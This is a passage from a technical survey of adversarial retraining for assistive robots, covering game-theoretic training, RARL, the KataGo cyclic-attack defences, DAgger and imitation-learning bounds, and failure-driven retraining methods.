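If a re-attack succeeds, engineers can retrain the robot and attack it again. But the robot may never become harder to beat, even if each round of retraining teaches it to defeat the latest adversary every time. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a robot trained against an adversary that always plays rock learns to play paper. The next adversary plays scissors, so the robot switches to rock. The one after that plays paper, so the robot switches to scissors. Another adversary then plays rock, and the robot returns to paper.

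*Fictitious play* avoids this by having each side respond to everything the other has played, instead of only its latest strategy. Once rock, paper and scissors are equally common in the adversary's history, every move earns the robot the same on average, so it gains nothing by switching. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the frequencies with which each side has played its strategies approach an equilibrium. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related result for players who see only noisy payoffs. Their average play also converges if the game has an equilibrium in which they use every strategy.

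The *double oracle* method keeps a small set of strategies for each side, finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets, and then adds each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mix of strategies. If both sides start with only rock, they add paper. The equilibrium is now to play paper every time, so they add scissors. With all three moves, each side plays them equally often, and the method stops because no further move would help. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) apply the same idea to neural networks, using reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. ROTATE also keeps a growing population of partners, so the robot doesn't train only against the latest one.

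### What the theory guarantees

A zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value $v$ that satisfies

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_R,\pi_H)\right] = \min_{q}\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_R,\pi_H)\right] = v$$

Here $p$ is the robot's random mixture of policies and $q$ is the adversary's. A robot that plays its equilibrium mixture earns at least $v$ on average against every adversary, including those that nobody has trained yet.

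The assistive training loop fits this theory better than one might expect. Suppose that the robot trains on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial partners, and that the adversary pays a price $\lambda$ for unnatural movement. Both sides are then competing over a single quantity:

$$U(\pi_R,\pi'_H) = (1-\varepsilon)\,J_{\text{ord}}(\pi_R) + \varepsilon\left[J(\pi_R,\pi'_H) + \lambda D(\pi'_H)\right]$$

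where $J_{\text{ord}}$ is the average return with ordinary partners. The robot can't affect $D$, so maximizing $U$ leads it to the same policy as maximizing its usual mixture objective. The adversary can't affect $J_{\text{ord}}$, so minimizing $U$ is equivalent to its usual search. This only works if naturalness depends on the person alone. RIGID's score also depends on the robot, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

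The guarantee may also be useless in a cooperative task, where a partner who refuses to help can reduce $v$ to zero. When Lauffer and colleagues trained unrestricted adversaries against their coin-collecting agents, every agent scored zero, so the test couldn't distinguish robust policies from fragile ones.

An equilibrium also guarantees less when both agents share a reward. If one pair of agents passes in a corridor by keeping left and another pair by keeping right, both pairs are at an equilibrium, but they collide if they swap members. In a zero-sum game, a player loses nothing by using its strategy from one equilibrium against the opponent's strategy from another. Cycles are also harder to rule out when the game is not zero-sum. Vinitsky and colleagues point to a version of rock-paper-scissors that is not zero-sum, in which players who keep responding to each other never converge.

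Neural networks weaken the guarantees even in zero-sum games. Czempin and Gleave (2022) explain in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that reinforcement learning may miss the best response because it gets stuck in a local optimum or because the network can't represent the right policy.

A single network may also be unable to represent the adversary's mixture of strategies. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot walking east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean that way and may fall over when the wind stops. A standard adversary policy chooses a random amount of wind at each step, which largely cancels out over time, so it can't prepare the robot for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction. A population of adversaries can do this because one can blow from the north and another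 from the south.

### Training both sides together

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, trains the robot and its adversary together from the start. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method because a robot can overfit to a fixed adversary. The adversary pushes on chosen parts of the robot's body, such as its feet, and earns the negative of the robot's reward. The two take turns training, starting with the robot, and each is frozen while the other trains.

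Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated control tasks. In the best runs, the reward without disturbance rose from 5,093 to 5,444 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a walking robot. It hardly changed in the other three tasks. The policies also performed better when mass and friction changed. To re-attack the policies, the team froze them and trained new adversaries against them. The RARL policies earned more reward than ordinary ones, which the team attributes to their having trained against similar adversaries.

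Later results were less favourable. Vinitsky and colleagues tested robots with unfamiliar combinations of friction on different parts of the body. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs. "Random variation" means training with randomly chosen mass and friction instead of an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random variation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
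| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary helped the one-legged Hopper here, but in another set of tests Hopper did slightly worse with one adversary than with none. Three adversaries were better than one for every robot, though the gain for Ant was small. Adding more stopped helping Hopper, perhaps because the adversaries shared a fixed amount of training, so each got less practice. The team suspects that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because they had chosen by hand where it could push.

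Other researchers have found the joint training unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that it can fail to converge even in basic linear control problems. In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020), a RARL controller worked well under normal conditions but lost control under adversarial disturbances in some test systems.

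*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the instability to adversaries that keep pushing a robot that is already falling. The robot learns little from such episodes, so the method gives the adversary less reward for attacking in these states. When a running robot trained this way was attacked again, it scored an average of 300, compared with 258 for RARL. The standard deviations were around 50 with only five runs per method, so the advantage is uncertain.

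### The Go defences

The board game Go provides the hardest test of repeated retraining. The best programs play far better than people, an adversary can only make legal moves, and the game is zero-sum. Tseng and colleagues studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. An earlier adversary had beaten it in 97 per cent of games by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this *cyclic attack*, and the adversary was otherwise so weak that they could beat it.

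KataGo's developers had already started training the program on positions from the cyclic attack. At first 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a per cent did. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then continued training that adversary against the new program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent, and the extra training used only 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence. Its new strategy was a slight variation on the old one.

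Another adversary exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. This adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search to choose its moves. After the developers added positions from both attacks to the training, these adversaries won at most 3 per cent of games under the same conditions. However, another cyclic adversary won 75 per cent of games against the retrained program.

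The second defence repeated the whole loop nine times. In each round, the program played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the new program. The training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. He and colleagues used a similar share of adversarial training, 15 per cent, for the scratching robot.

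With enough search, each new program could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so the repeated retraining did not produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle. But small variations on the cyclic attack, which look much the same to a person, kept working. The final adversary won 59 per cent of games against the final program at 4,096 search steps per move, and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training the adversary took about a quarter of the compute used to train the program.

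For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They trained this program from scratch without any adversarial positions to test whether the convolutional architecture caused the vulnerability, and found that it did not.

| Defence | Win rate of an earlier adversary | Win rate of a new adversary |
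|---|---:|---:|
| Positions from the cyclic attack | 0% | 92% |
| Positions from later attacks added | 3% | 75% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | about 3% | 59% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

In the last two rows, the program had more search time against the new adversary, which should have made the program harder to beat. The attack on the transformer also took more compute, relative to the program's, than the other attacks did. Including its earlier training, that adversary had used more than four times as much compute as the program.

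The defences made attacks harder. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate programs, won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defences also weakened the program in ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the nine-round program in 66 per cent of games when both had the same search time.

Finding attacks also took far more compute than learning to resist them. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the defending programs used 282. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a much larger collection of attacks might work, if researchers could find them with less compute.

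Later work has not overturned this result. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the estimated success rate of the cyclic attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 recorded games from the original adversary, and every defence in the table above also did well against old attacks. In the video game StarCraft II, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PATROL, a defence based on game theory, collapsed when the attackers trained again. Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training attackers and defenders together led to roughly steady gains against attacks kept out of training.

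### Training with more varied opponents

Czempin and Gleave tested whether attacking a policy takes more computation when the policy has trained against a larger population of opponents. In two simple competitive games, they compared population training with *self-play*, in which an agent trains against itself or one other learner. They trained each agent for 25 million steps, then froze it and trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps.

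In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. New adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform an agent trained by self-play. Against an agent that had trained with 80 opponents, adversaries needed almost twice as many. Training with 20, 40 or 60 opponents also helped, and the benefit tended to grow with the number of opponents, though the trend was noisy. However, each of the 80 opponents also trained for 25 million steps, so the defence took about 81 times as many steps as training one agent. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents too.

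The other game, Simple Push, required far fewer opponents. One player has to work out which of two landmarks is the target by watching the other player, much as the scratching robot has to infer where the itch is. Training against two opponents made this player clearly more robust, and training against 16 was no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many numbers describe its state. This is another reason to choose training partners that require different responses.

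Simple Push also shows that irrelevant information can create a weakness. The attack worked only after the researchers added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless symbols. The trained agents responded to the symbols, although the best policy would ignore them.

An ordinary partner can sometimes provide enough variety without adversarial training. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) trained five robots to put two boxes on a cart while a simulated person moved on the other side of a road. Neither the robots nor the person could cross the road, so the person could not physically affect the task. During training, the person took a random action at every step, so they seldom moved far.

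The robots completed the task almost perfectly with their training partner. But adversaries trained against them could make them freeze by loitering near the edge of the map, where the training partner rarely went. Some of these adversaries also worked against robots they hadn't been trained against. In one case, a robot's return fell by 6.05 points. The highest possible return was 6, but robots lose points for wasting time, so returns can be negative.

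Lim and Soh then trained new robots with a person who walked in one random direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, and so covered much more of the map. The new robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points with every adversary, about the same as with the original partner. They still used the person's position rather than learning to ignore it.

The paper does not make clear whether the researchers trained these adversaries against the new robots or reused the old ones. If they reused them, the result shows that wider coverage protects against known attacks, but not that it would protect against adversaries trained against the new robots. The result also comes from a small, flat map that one person can explore thoroughly. A robot arm's movements are harder to cover because it has many joints and the order and timing of its movements matter. Lim and Soh doubt that such broad coverage is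 practical in more complex settings.

### A person is not an optimising attacker

The Go results do not necessarily rule out a dependable assistive robot, because a person who wants an itch scratched is not trying to defeat the robot. The Go adversaries trained for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to find positions that no ordinary opponent would aim for. People adapt to a robot over repeated sessions, but usually because they want its help. Preparing an assistive robot for the ways people plausibly move may matter more than making it resist the worst movement an optimiser can find.

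Results for the walking robots partly support this view. Randomly varying mass and friction, without an adversary, produced the best results for Hopper and Ant. But it made HalfCheetah much worse than ordinary training did, because the robot performed well at low friction and poorly over the rest of the range. Training across a range of conditions therefore doesn't guarantee good performance throughout that range.

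Random coverage is also inefficient for rare failures, which an adversarial search can look for directly. Suppose that one session in 10,000 includes a natural movement that makes the robot strike the person. A hundred robots each running 20 sessions a day would encounter this movement about once every five days. In simulation, engineers would need about 30,000 random episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. In the 50,000 episodes that Erickson and colleagues used to train a policy, it would occur about five times, which is probably too few for the robot to learn from.

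It therefore makes sense to train with a broad range of plausible people, then use re-attacks limited to movements a person might make to find what the training missed. Engineers could judge the remaining failures by a standard that Tseng and colleagues propose for Go. They consider a program robust if there is no point in a game where an ordinary human player could take over and reliably get a much better result without hindsight. For an assistive robot, the comparison would be with a carer. If a carer would have handled a sudden jerk of the person's arm without difficulty, the robot should handle it too.

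## Comparison with DAgger and other imitation methods

In *imitation learning*, a robot learns from an expert's actions instead of a reward. The expert can be a person, a planning program or another trained policy. For example, a carer who can cope with a sudden jerk of the arm could teach a robot to do the same. He et al. describe their retraining as a variant of DAgger, an imitation method with mathematical guarantees, so it matters whether the description is accurate.

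### Behaviour cloning

The simplest imitation method is *behaviour cloning*. An expert performs the task while engineers record each state and the action the expert took there. A network then learns to predict the action from the state by ordinary supervised learning, with no reward or trial and error.

Behavioural cloning is weak because the recordings cover only states the expert reaches. If a cloned scratching robot drifts two centimetres off course, the recordings contain no example of how to get back, because the expert never drifted. The robot then probably drifts further, into states even less like the recorded ones. This is distribution shift again, but the robot's own errors cause it, even if the person moves exactly as in the recordings.

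Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found that cloned players failed in two video games because the expert's demonstrations did not show how to recover from mistakes. In a kart-racing game, recording more laps by a human expert did not improve the cloned driver, since the laps were all much alike. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, and the cloned player sometimes got stuck right against one.

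### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the learner make its mistakes and ask the expert about them:

1. **Clone the expert.** Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. **Run the learner.** Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. **Ask the expert.** For each of those states, record what the expert would have done.
4. **Add the answers** to all the earlier data.
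5. **Retrain** on the whole dataset, then return to step 2.

At the end, engineers keep the policy that performed best in validation. The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, so that a poor learner doesn't fill the dataset with one kind of mistake. This made little difference in the Mario game, where stages were about 4,200 long. The player covered an average distance of 3,030 when the expert's share of steps halved each round and 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round.

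In the kart game, DAgger added one lap of data per round. The driver almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never did after 15.

### Quadratic and linear error bounds

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, each worth a reward between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert $\pi^*$ visits, the cloned policy $\pi$ chooses a different action a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The chance of at least one disagreement in an episode is then at most $T\varepsilon$. In the worst case a single disagreement ruins the whole episode, which costs $T$, so

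$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

With 1 per cent error over 100 steps, the length of an episode in He and colleagues' scratching task, the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is the entire reward, so the bound allows any loss. Real losses may be smaller. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts a sequence, with each prediction depending on the one before. With the same numbers, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with 1 if the errors did not affect each other.

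A better bound applies if the error rate $\varepsilon$ holds on the states that the learner reaches itself. Imagine that the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert then takes over. Letting the learner act for one more step makes a difference only if it disagrees with the expert there. Let $u$ be the most that one such disagreement can cost when the expert acts from then on. Adding up the steps gives

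$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert can recover from any mistake while losing at most 1 point, the learner in the example loses at most 1 of its 100 points. But $u$ can be as large as 100 if a mistake can be irreversible, such as a blow that ends the session, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

DAgger searches for a policy that meets this condition. Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of its policies loses no more than $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over the $N$ rounds. This rate may well be above 1 per cent, because mistakes lead to harder states. The proof also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which can be true for simple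 linear controllers but generally isn't for neural networks.

### Later results on behaviour cloning

The contrast between quadratic and linear growth is less sharp than it looks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measured error by the episode instead of by the step. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the learner would depart from the expert anywhere along one of the expert's episodes, and $R$ the highest possible total reward. Then

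$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le R\rho$$

With $R = 100$ and $\rho$ at 1 per cent, cloning loses at most 1 point, the same as the learner in the DAgger example. But an error in 1 per cent of episodes is a much stricter condition than an error in 1 per cent of steps. Foster and colleagues' main result is that cloning can meet it with a reasonable amount of data. If $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

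$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

When one network chooses the actions at every step, $|\Pi|$ need not grow with the length of the episode. The loss then grows only linearly with $T$, through $R$. The result requires an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, a learner that can represent the expert's policy exactly, and training that maximizes the log-probability of the expert's actions. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, no method that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better on every problem.

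DAgger can still help in some cases. In one of their examples, the expert's opening move is very hard to copy, but a wrong opening is easy to correct. DAgger learns the correction quickly, while cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the opening. In another example, a single state would reveal what the expert is trying to do, but neither the expert nor the learner ever visits it, so DAgger learns nothing from it. A method that deliberately steers towards that state learns almost at once. Adversarial search has a similar advantage, because it takes the robot to states that neither ordinary practice nor an expert's demonstrations would reach.

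The results may also be too optimistic for robot arms. A robot that can set its joints to any value in a range will almost never match an expert's action exactly, so in theory $\rho$ stays close to 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when disturbances die out on their own and the expert moves smoothly. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two systems, and the feedback that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will fail in one of them, whatever algorithm produced it.

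These are worst cases. In Foster and colleagues' test with a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, the loss did not grow noticeably with episode length. Simchowitz and colleagues found ways to reduce the problem, such as committing to several actions at a time or using demonstrations that cover a wider range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both remedies. How much a robot needs DAgger therefore depends on the robot, the task and the variety of the demonstrations, as well as episode length.

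### Is adversarial retraining a variant of DAgger?

Robust GT, the policy that He and colleagues retrained on RIGID's failures, differs from a DAgger learner in several ways:

| | DAgger | Robust GT |
|---|---|---|
| Where new states come from | The learner acts in its usual surroundings | The learner acts with partners trained to make it fail |
| Where better actions come from | An expert names the right action | PPO reinforces actions that earn more reward |
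| What happens to old cases | All earlier answers stay in the dataset | The original person appears in 85% of new episodes |
| Number of rounds | Many | One |
| Guarantee | Small loss relative to the expert, under the conditions above | None |

DAgger and adversarial training both train the learner on states where it fails. But PPO always trains on states that the current policy reaches, which is what DAgger added to behaviour cloning, so a robot trained with PPO practises recovering from its own mistakes from the start. It lacks experience with unfamiliar people, and more rounds with its usual partner would not provide that. The adversary fills this gap, which DAgger was not designed to address.

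Changing the partner also means that DAgger's guarantee no longer applies, because it covers only the environment where the learner collected its states. A robot that does well when 15 per cent of its partners are adversarial is not guaranteed to do well with a person who resembles neither the adversarial partners nor the others.

An expert can name the right action even if the learner would never have tried it. A robot that learns from reward alone must first find a better action by trial and error, so adversarial retraining depends heavily on the failures being solvable and the starting policy being capable. The advantage of reward is that the robot isn't limited by an expert's skill. An imitation bound only limits how much worse the learner is than its expert, so a mediocre expert may produce a mediocre learner.

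The treatment of old data matters less than the table might suggest. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts DAgger, which trains on everything collected so far, with most reinforcement learning, which uses only fresh data. However, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that DAgger's guarantees do not depend on pooling the data. They hold for any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. (This "regret" compares policies over a sequence of rounds, unlike cooperative regret, which concerns one partner.)

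The no-regret argument is the strongest reason to connect DAgger with the full training loop. Let $\pi_i$ be the learner's policy in round $i$, and let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of any policy $\pi$ on the states that $\pi_i$ reached. For a no-regret learner,

$$\min_i \ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N$$

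where $\gamma_N$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The left-hand side is the error of one of the policies on its own states, which is what DAgger needs to keep small.

Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the negated return of $\pi$ with the adversary trained against $\pi_i$. The same inequality holds, but its left-hand side is now a policy's loss under re-attack. If one policy could perform well against all the adversaries in the sequence, then at least one of the trained policies performs about as well, on average, against the new adversary trained to attack it.

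The no-regret condition is hard to meet. A robot that keeps cycling through strategies at rock-paper-scissors does not meet it, and neural networks trained with PPO have no general guarantee of meeting it. The argument also does not apply to Robust GT, because He and colleagues retrained their robot only once. Their description fits a loop with many rounds and a growing pool of partners better than it fits their own experiment.

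### The expert in RIGID's robot training

The scratching robot did learn from an expert at an earlier stage. He and colleagues trained its policy with the frozen simulated person for about 2.3 million steps, and used the robot that had originally trained alongside that person as its expert. The new policy minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = 1 \cdot L_{\text{imitation}} + 0.1 \cdot L_{\text{RL}}$$

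The imitation loss measures how far the robot's actions are from the expert's, and the other term is the usual PPO loss. PPO collects data by running the learner, so the expert presumably supplied better actions for states that the learner had reached. If so, the robot's original training lacked only DAgger's pooling of old data, and it resembled DAgger more closely than the retraining did.

He et al. do not say whether they kept the imitation loss when they retrained the robot as Robust GT. This affects how to interpret their result, because the expert had trained with the ordinary person and never with RIGID's adversaries. With those adversaries, the actions it gave the robot to imitate could be as bad as the robot's own.

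A simplified example shows how far such advice could keep the robot from the best action. Suppose the expert's action is 0, the best action is 1, and both losses are squared distances on the same scale. The robot then chooses the action $a$ that minimizes $a^2 + 0.1(a-1)^2$, which is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9 per cent of the way from the expert's action to the best one. The real losses have different scales, so the expert's influence could be much weaker or stronger.

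If the team kept the imitation loss, it may also have helped Robust GT preserve its perfect success rate with ordinary partners, since the expert's guidance about those partners was good. That success rate would then be partly due to the expert, not only to the 85 per cent of episodes that were ordinary. The expert may even have helped somewhat with adversaries, because its partner's behaviour had kept changing during their joint training. If the team dropped the imitation loss, the retraining was plain reinforcement learning. Running both versions would show how much the expert contributed.

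A better expert for each adversarial partner would be a best response, meaning a policy trained to perform as well as possible with that partner. Engineers already need to train such policies to check that a failure is solvable. They could run the robot with an adversarial partner, label each state it visits with the action the best response would take, and add these examples to a growing dataset. This would be a variant of DAgger in which an adversary chooses the partners.

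Imitation is difficult when the expert knows something the learner cannot observe. Suppose one expert has trained only with people whose forearm itches and another only with people whose upper arm itches, so each goes straight to the right spot. A learner that copies both but can't yet tell where the itch is will tend to average their actions, and may end up hovering near the elbow. An expert for this task has to work from the same observations as the robot and take the time to find out what the person wants.

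### Experts in difficult situations

Several methods combine a search for failures with imitation. An early example from self-driving is *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), which adjusted the paths of surrounding vehicles until a car trained by imitation crashed in simulation. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact state then drove through the same scenes, and its successful runs were added as training data. The retrained car had fewer collisions, both in new scenes generated by the search and in scenes designed by hand. As in RIGID, an adversary creates the situations, but an expert demonstrates what to do in them. Unlike DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reaches, *KING* collects whole demonstrations.

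A person can fill the same role on a real robot. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks such as putting a marker into a holder. An operator places the objects, watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Failures clustered by starting position. One policy succeeded 86 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. Each new round of training therefore repeats some of the positions where the robot has just failed, and uses the remaining episodes for positions far from any it has tried.

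Ankile and colleagues also point out that if the robot drops an object and the operator corrects this by picking it up, the robot learns to pick up dropped objects but not to avoid dropping them. So after a mistake like this, the operator demonstrates the whole task from the start. In the marker task, the success rate after one round was 38 per cent with these extra demonstrations and 14 per cent without them. After the second round, the rates were nearly equal, at 47 per cent with them and 48 per cent without.

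The full method beat a standard version of DAgger with human takeovers by 10 to 34 percentage points on three real tasks. But it also used a second network to choose among possible actions, so the choice of starting positions accounts for only part of that lead.

An expert simplifies the search for failures. Reinforcement learning works best on cases of medium difficulty, where the robot succeeds some of the time, but Ankile and colleagues note that an operator who can complete the task from any position can go directly to the hardest cases.

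### Imitating the robot's own successes

A robot can imitate its own successful runs when no expert is available. *Q-DEG*, the method in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, does this for vision-language-action models, which act on camera images and written instructions. A quality-diversity search varies 25 numbers that describe a scene, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. It runs the model four times in each scene and keeps scenes with both failures and successes. The model then learns by behaviour cloning from its shortest successful run in each of these scenes, together with 10 per cent of its original training data.

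The researchers tested three models on ten standard tasks and on difficult scenes held out of training. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after retraining. "Worst-case search" optimizes only for high failure rates, not variety.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default tasks | 96.8 → 89.6 | 96.2 → 93.8 | 98.4 → 95.6 |
| From random variation | 29.2 → 48.7 | 56.3 → 78.1 | 77.4 → 88.1 |
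| From worst-case search | 27.9 → 29.8 | 45.8 → 75.8 | 55.0 → 58.0 |
| From Q-DEG | 54.8 → 56.1 | 47.2 → 69.1 | 38.0 → 81.8 |

Every model improved on every set of difficult scenes, though π0-FAST barely improved on two of them. All three models became worse at the default tasks, where π0.5's failure rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent.

The amount of forgetting also depended on the new scenes. When the researchers retrained π0-FAST on successes from random variation instead, its success rate on the default tasks fell to 68.6 per cent. For OpenVLA-OFT, random variation caused slightly less forgetting than Q-DEG. Engineers therefore can't assume that a fixed share of old data will preserve ordinary performance.

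All the difficult test scenes came from searches against the models before retraining. Results on these scenes show that the improvement extends to unfamiliar scenes, but the researchers did not run a new search against the retrained models.

Q-DEG's filter has a real strength. A successful run proves that the failure is solvable, and that a policy with the robot's own observations can solve it. But four attempts are too few to find many of the solvable cases. If the model's true success rate in a scene is 10 per cent, the chance that all four attempts fail is

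$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

The filter discards a scene when all four attempts succeed or all four fail. It therefore discards about two in three scenes with a 10 per cent success rate, but only about one in eight with a 50 per cent success rate. Engineers would need 22 attempts per scene to keep nine in ten of the harder scenes. The filter thus keeps moderately difficult scenes more often than those where the model has most to learn. It also discards any scene where the current model always fails, even if another policy would usually succeed there.

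This can leave a weak model with nothing to imitate. The researchers sampled scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, using 3,200 attempts, enough for 800 scenes. They found an average of 179 usable scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST.

Self-imitation also can only teach the model successful responses it already produces at least occasionally. If a robot always flails when its arm is jerked, it has no successful response to copy. But PPO can reinforce a slightly better response before the robot has ever completed the task.

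### Recovery from perturbed failures

*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to DAgger. It uses a language-model agent to write the expert. The agent studies the robot's failed runs in simulation and groups those that went wrong in the same way. For each group, it writes one program to detect the failure and another to recover from it. It accepts a recovery program only if the program completes the failed step in at least 70 per cent of test cases, which directly checks that the failures are solvable.

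Each observed failure then yields several training cases. The agent shifts the robot and the objects slightly, without changing the type of failure, and runs the recovery program from each new position. Successful recoveries are added to those from all earlier rounds, and the robot trains on an equal mixture of recoveries and original demonstrations. In DAgger, the expert only labels the states the learner has reached with the action it would take, whereas here the recovery program takes control in such a state, or a modified copy of it, and finishes the step.

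Qi and colleagues ran two rounds on three sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks, starting from strong existing policies. The success rates are for the robot acting without the agent's help:

| Tasks | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 23% | 29% | 34% |
| RoboTwin | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| RoboCasa | 79% | 88% | 91% |

The robots also became better at recovering by themselves. On RoboTwin, the original policy recovered from 18 per cent of the failures the agent had targeted, and the retrained policy recovered from 54 per cent. Progress was uneven on individual tasks. The success rate for setting mousetraps in BEHAVIOR-1K rose from 20 to 25 per cent and then fell to 18.

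The second round also showed that failures change quickly after retraining. The detectors from the first round had correctly identified at least 94 per cent of the original policies' failures, but they identified only 54 to 72 per cent of the retrained policies' failures. After the agent revised them, they were about as accurate as before. Each round therefore needs new failures from the current policy, just as adversarial training needs new adversaries.

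A separate experiment on picking up trash tested what kind of expert data helps. It mainly measured the average share of the task's goals that the robot achieved. The variants with added data all used a similar amount of it.

| Added training data | Share of goals achieved |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.63 |
| More successful demonstrations, not aimed at failures | 0.64 |
| A separate recovery for each failure | 0.27 |
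| One recovery program per type of failure | 0.76 |
| The same, with perturbed failures | 0.84 |

Recoveries written separately for each failure made the robot much worse. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency, because an arm on a mobile base can reach the same object in many ways and the separate recoveries used different ones. A person who corrects a robot differently each time might cause the same problem. The result comes from one task with 40 test episodes per variant, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop to 0.27 is probably too large for that.

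None of the RoboCoEvo tasks includes a partner who moves. Shifting an object by a few centimetres preserves the type of failure fairly reliably, but a person may react to a change in the robot's position by moving differently. To generate perturbed failures this way for a scratching task, engineers would need a simulator that models that reaction well.

### Where the failures happen

He et al. object to DAgger mainly because the robot has to fail with real people before it can learn from those failures, which could injure someone. The objection is fair when DAgger is used during care, but the method does not require real people. The expert in the Mario game was a planning program, and RoboCoEvo collects all its failures in simulation.

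Human supervision can also limit the harm from failures on a real robot. In Ankile and colleagues' experiments, the robot and its operator together completed 98 per cent of 1,009 training episodes. But a mistake in those tasks usually meant a dropped or misplaced object. In the scratching task, the robot chooses a new action several times a second, so it could strike the person before an operator had time to react.

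DAgger with real people needs an expert and exposes someone to the robot's mistakes, but its data show how those people move. Simulated search harms nobody and can cover thousands of failures, but it prepares the robot only for people who resemble the simulated one. For a care robot, it is safer to start with simulated search and then use supervised sessions to find habits that the simulated person lacked.

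## Comparison with automatic curriculum learning

He and colleagues also describe their retraining as a form of *automatic curriculum learning*, in which an algorithm chooses training tasks according to the learner's current ability. A *curriculum* is a training distribution that changes along with the learner. If $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ rounds of training, $D_t$ is the distribution that supplies its next tasks, and $C$ is the rule for choosing them, then

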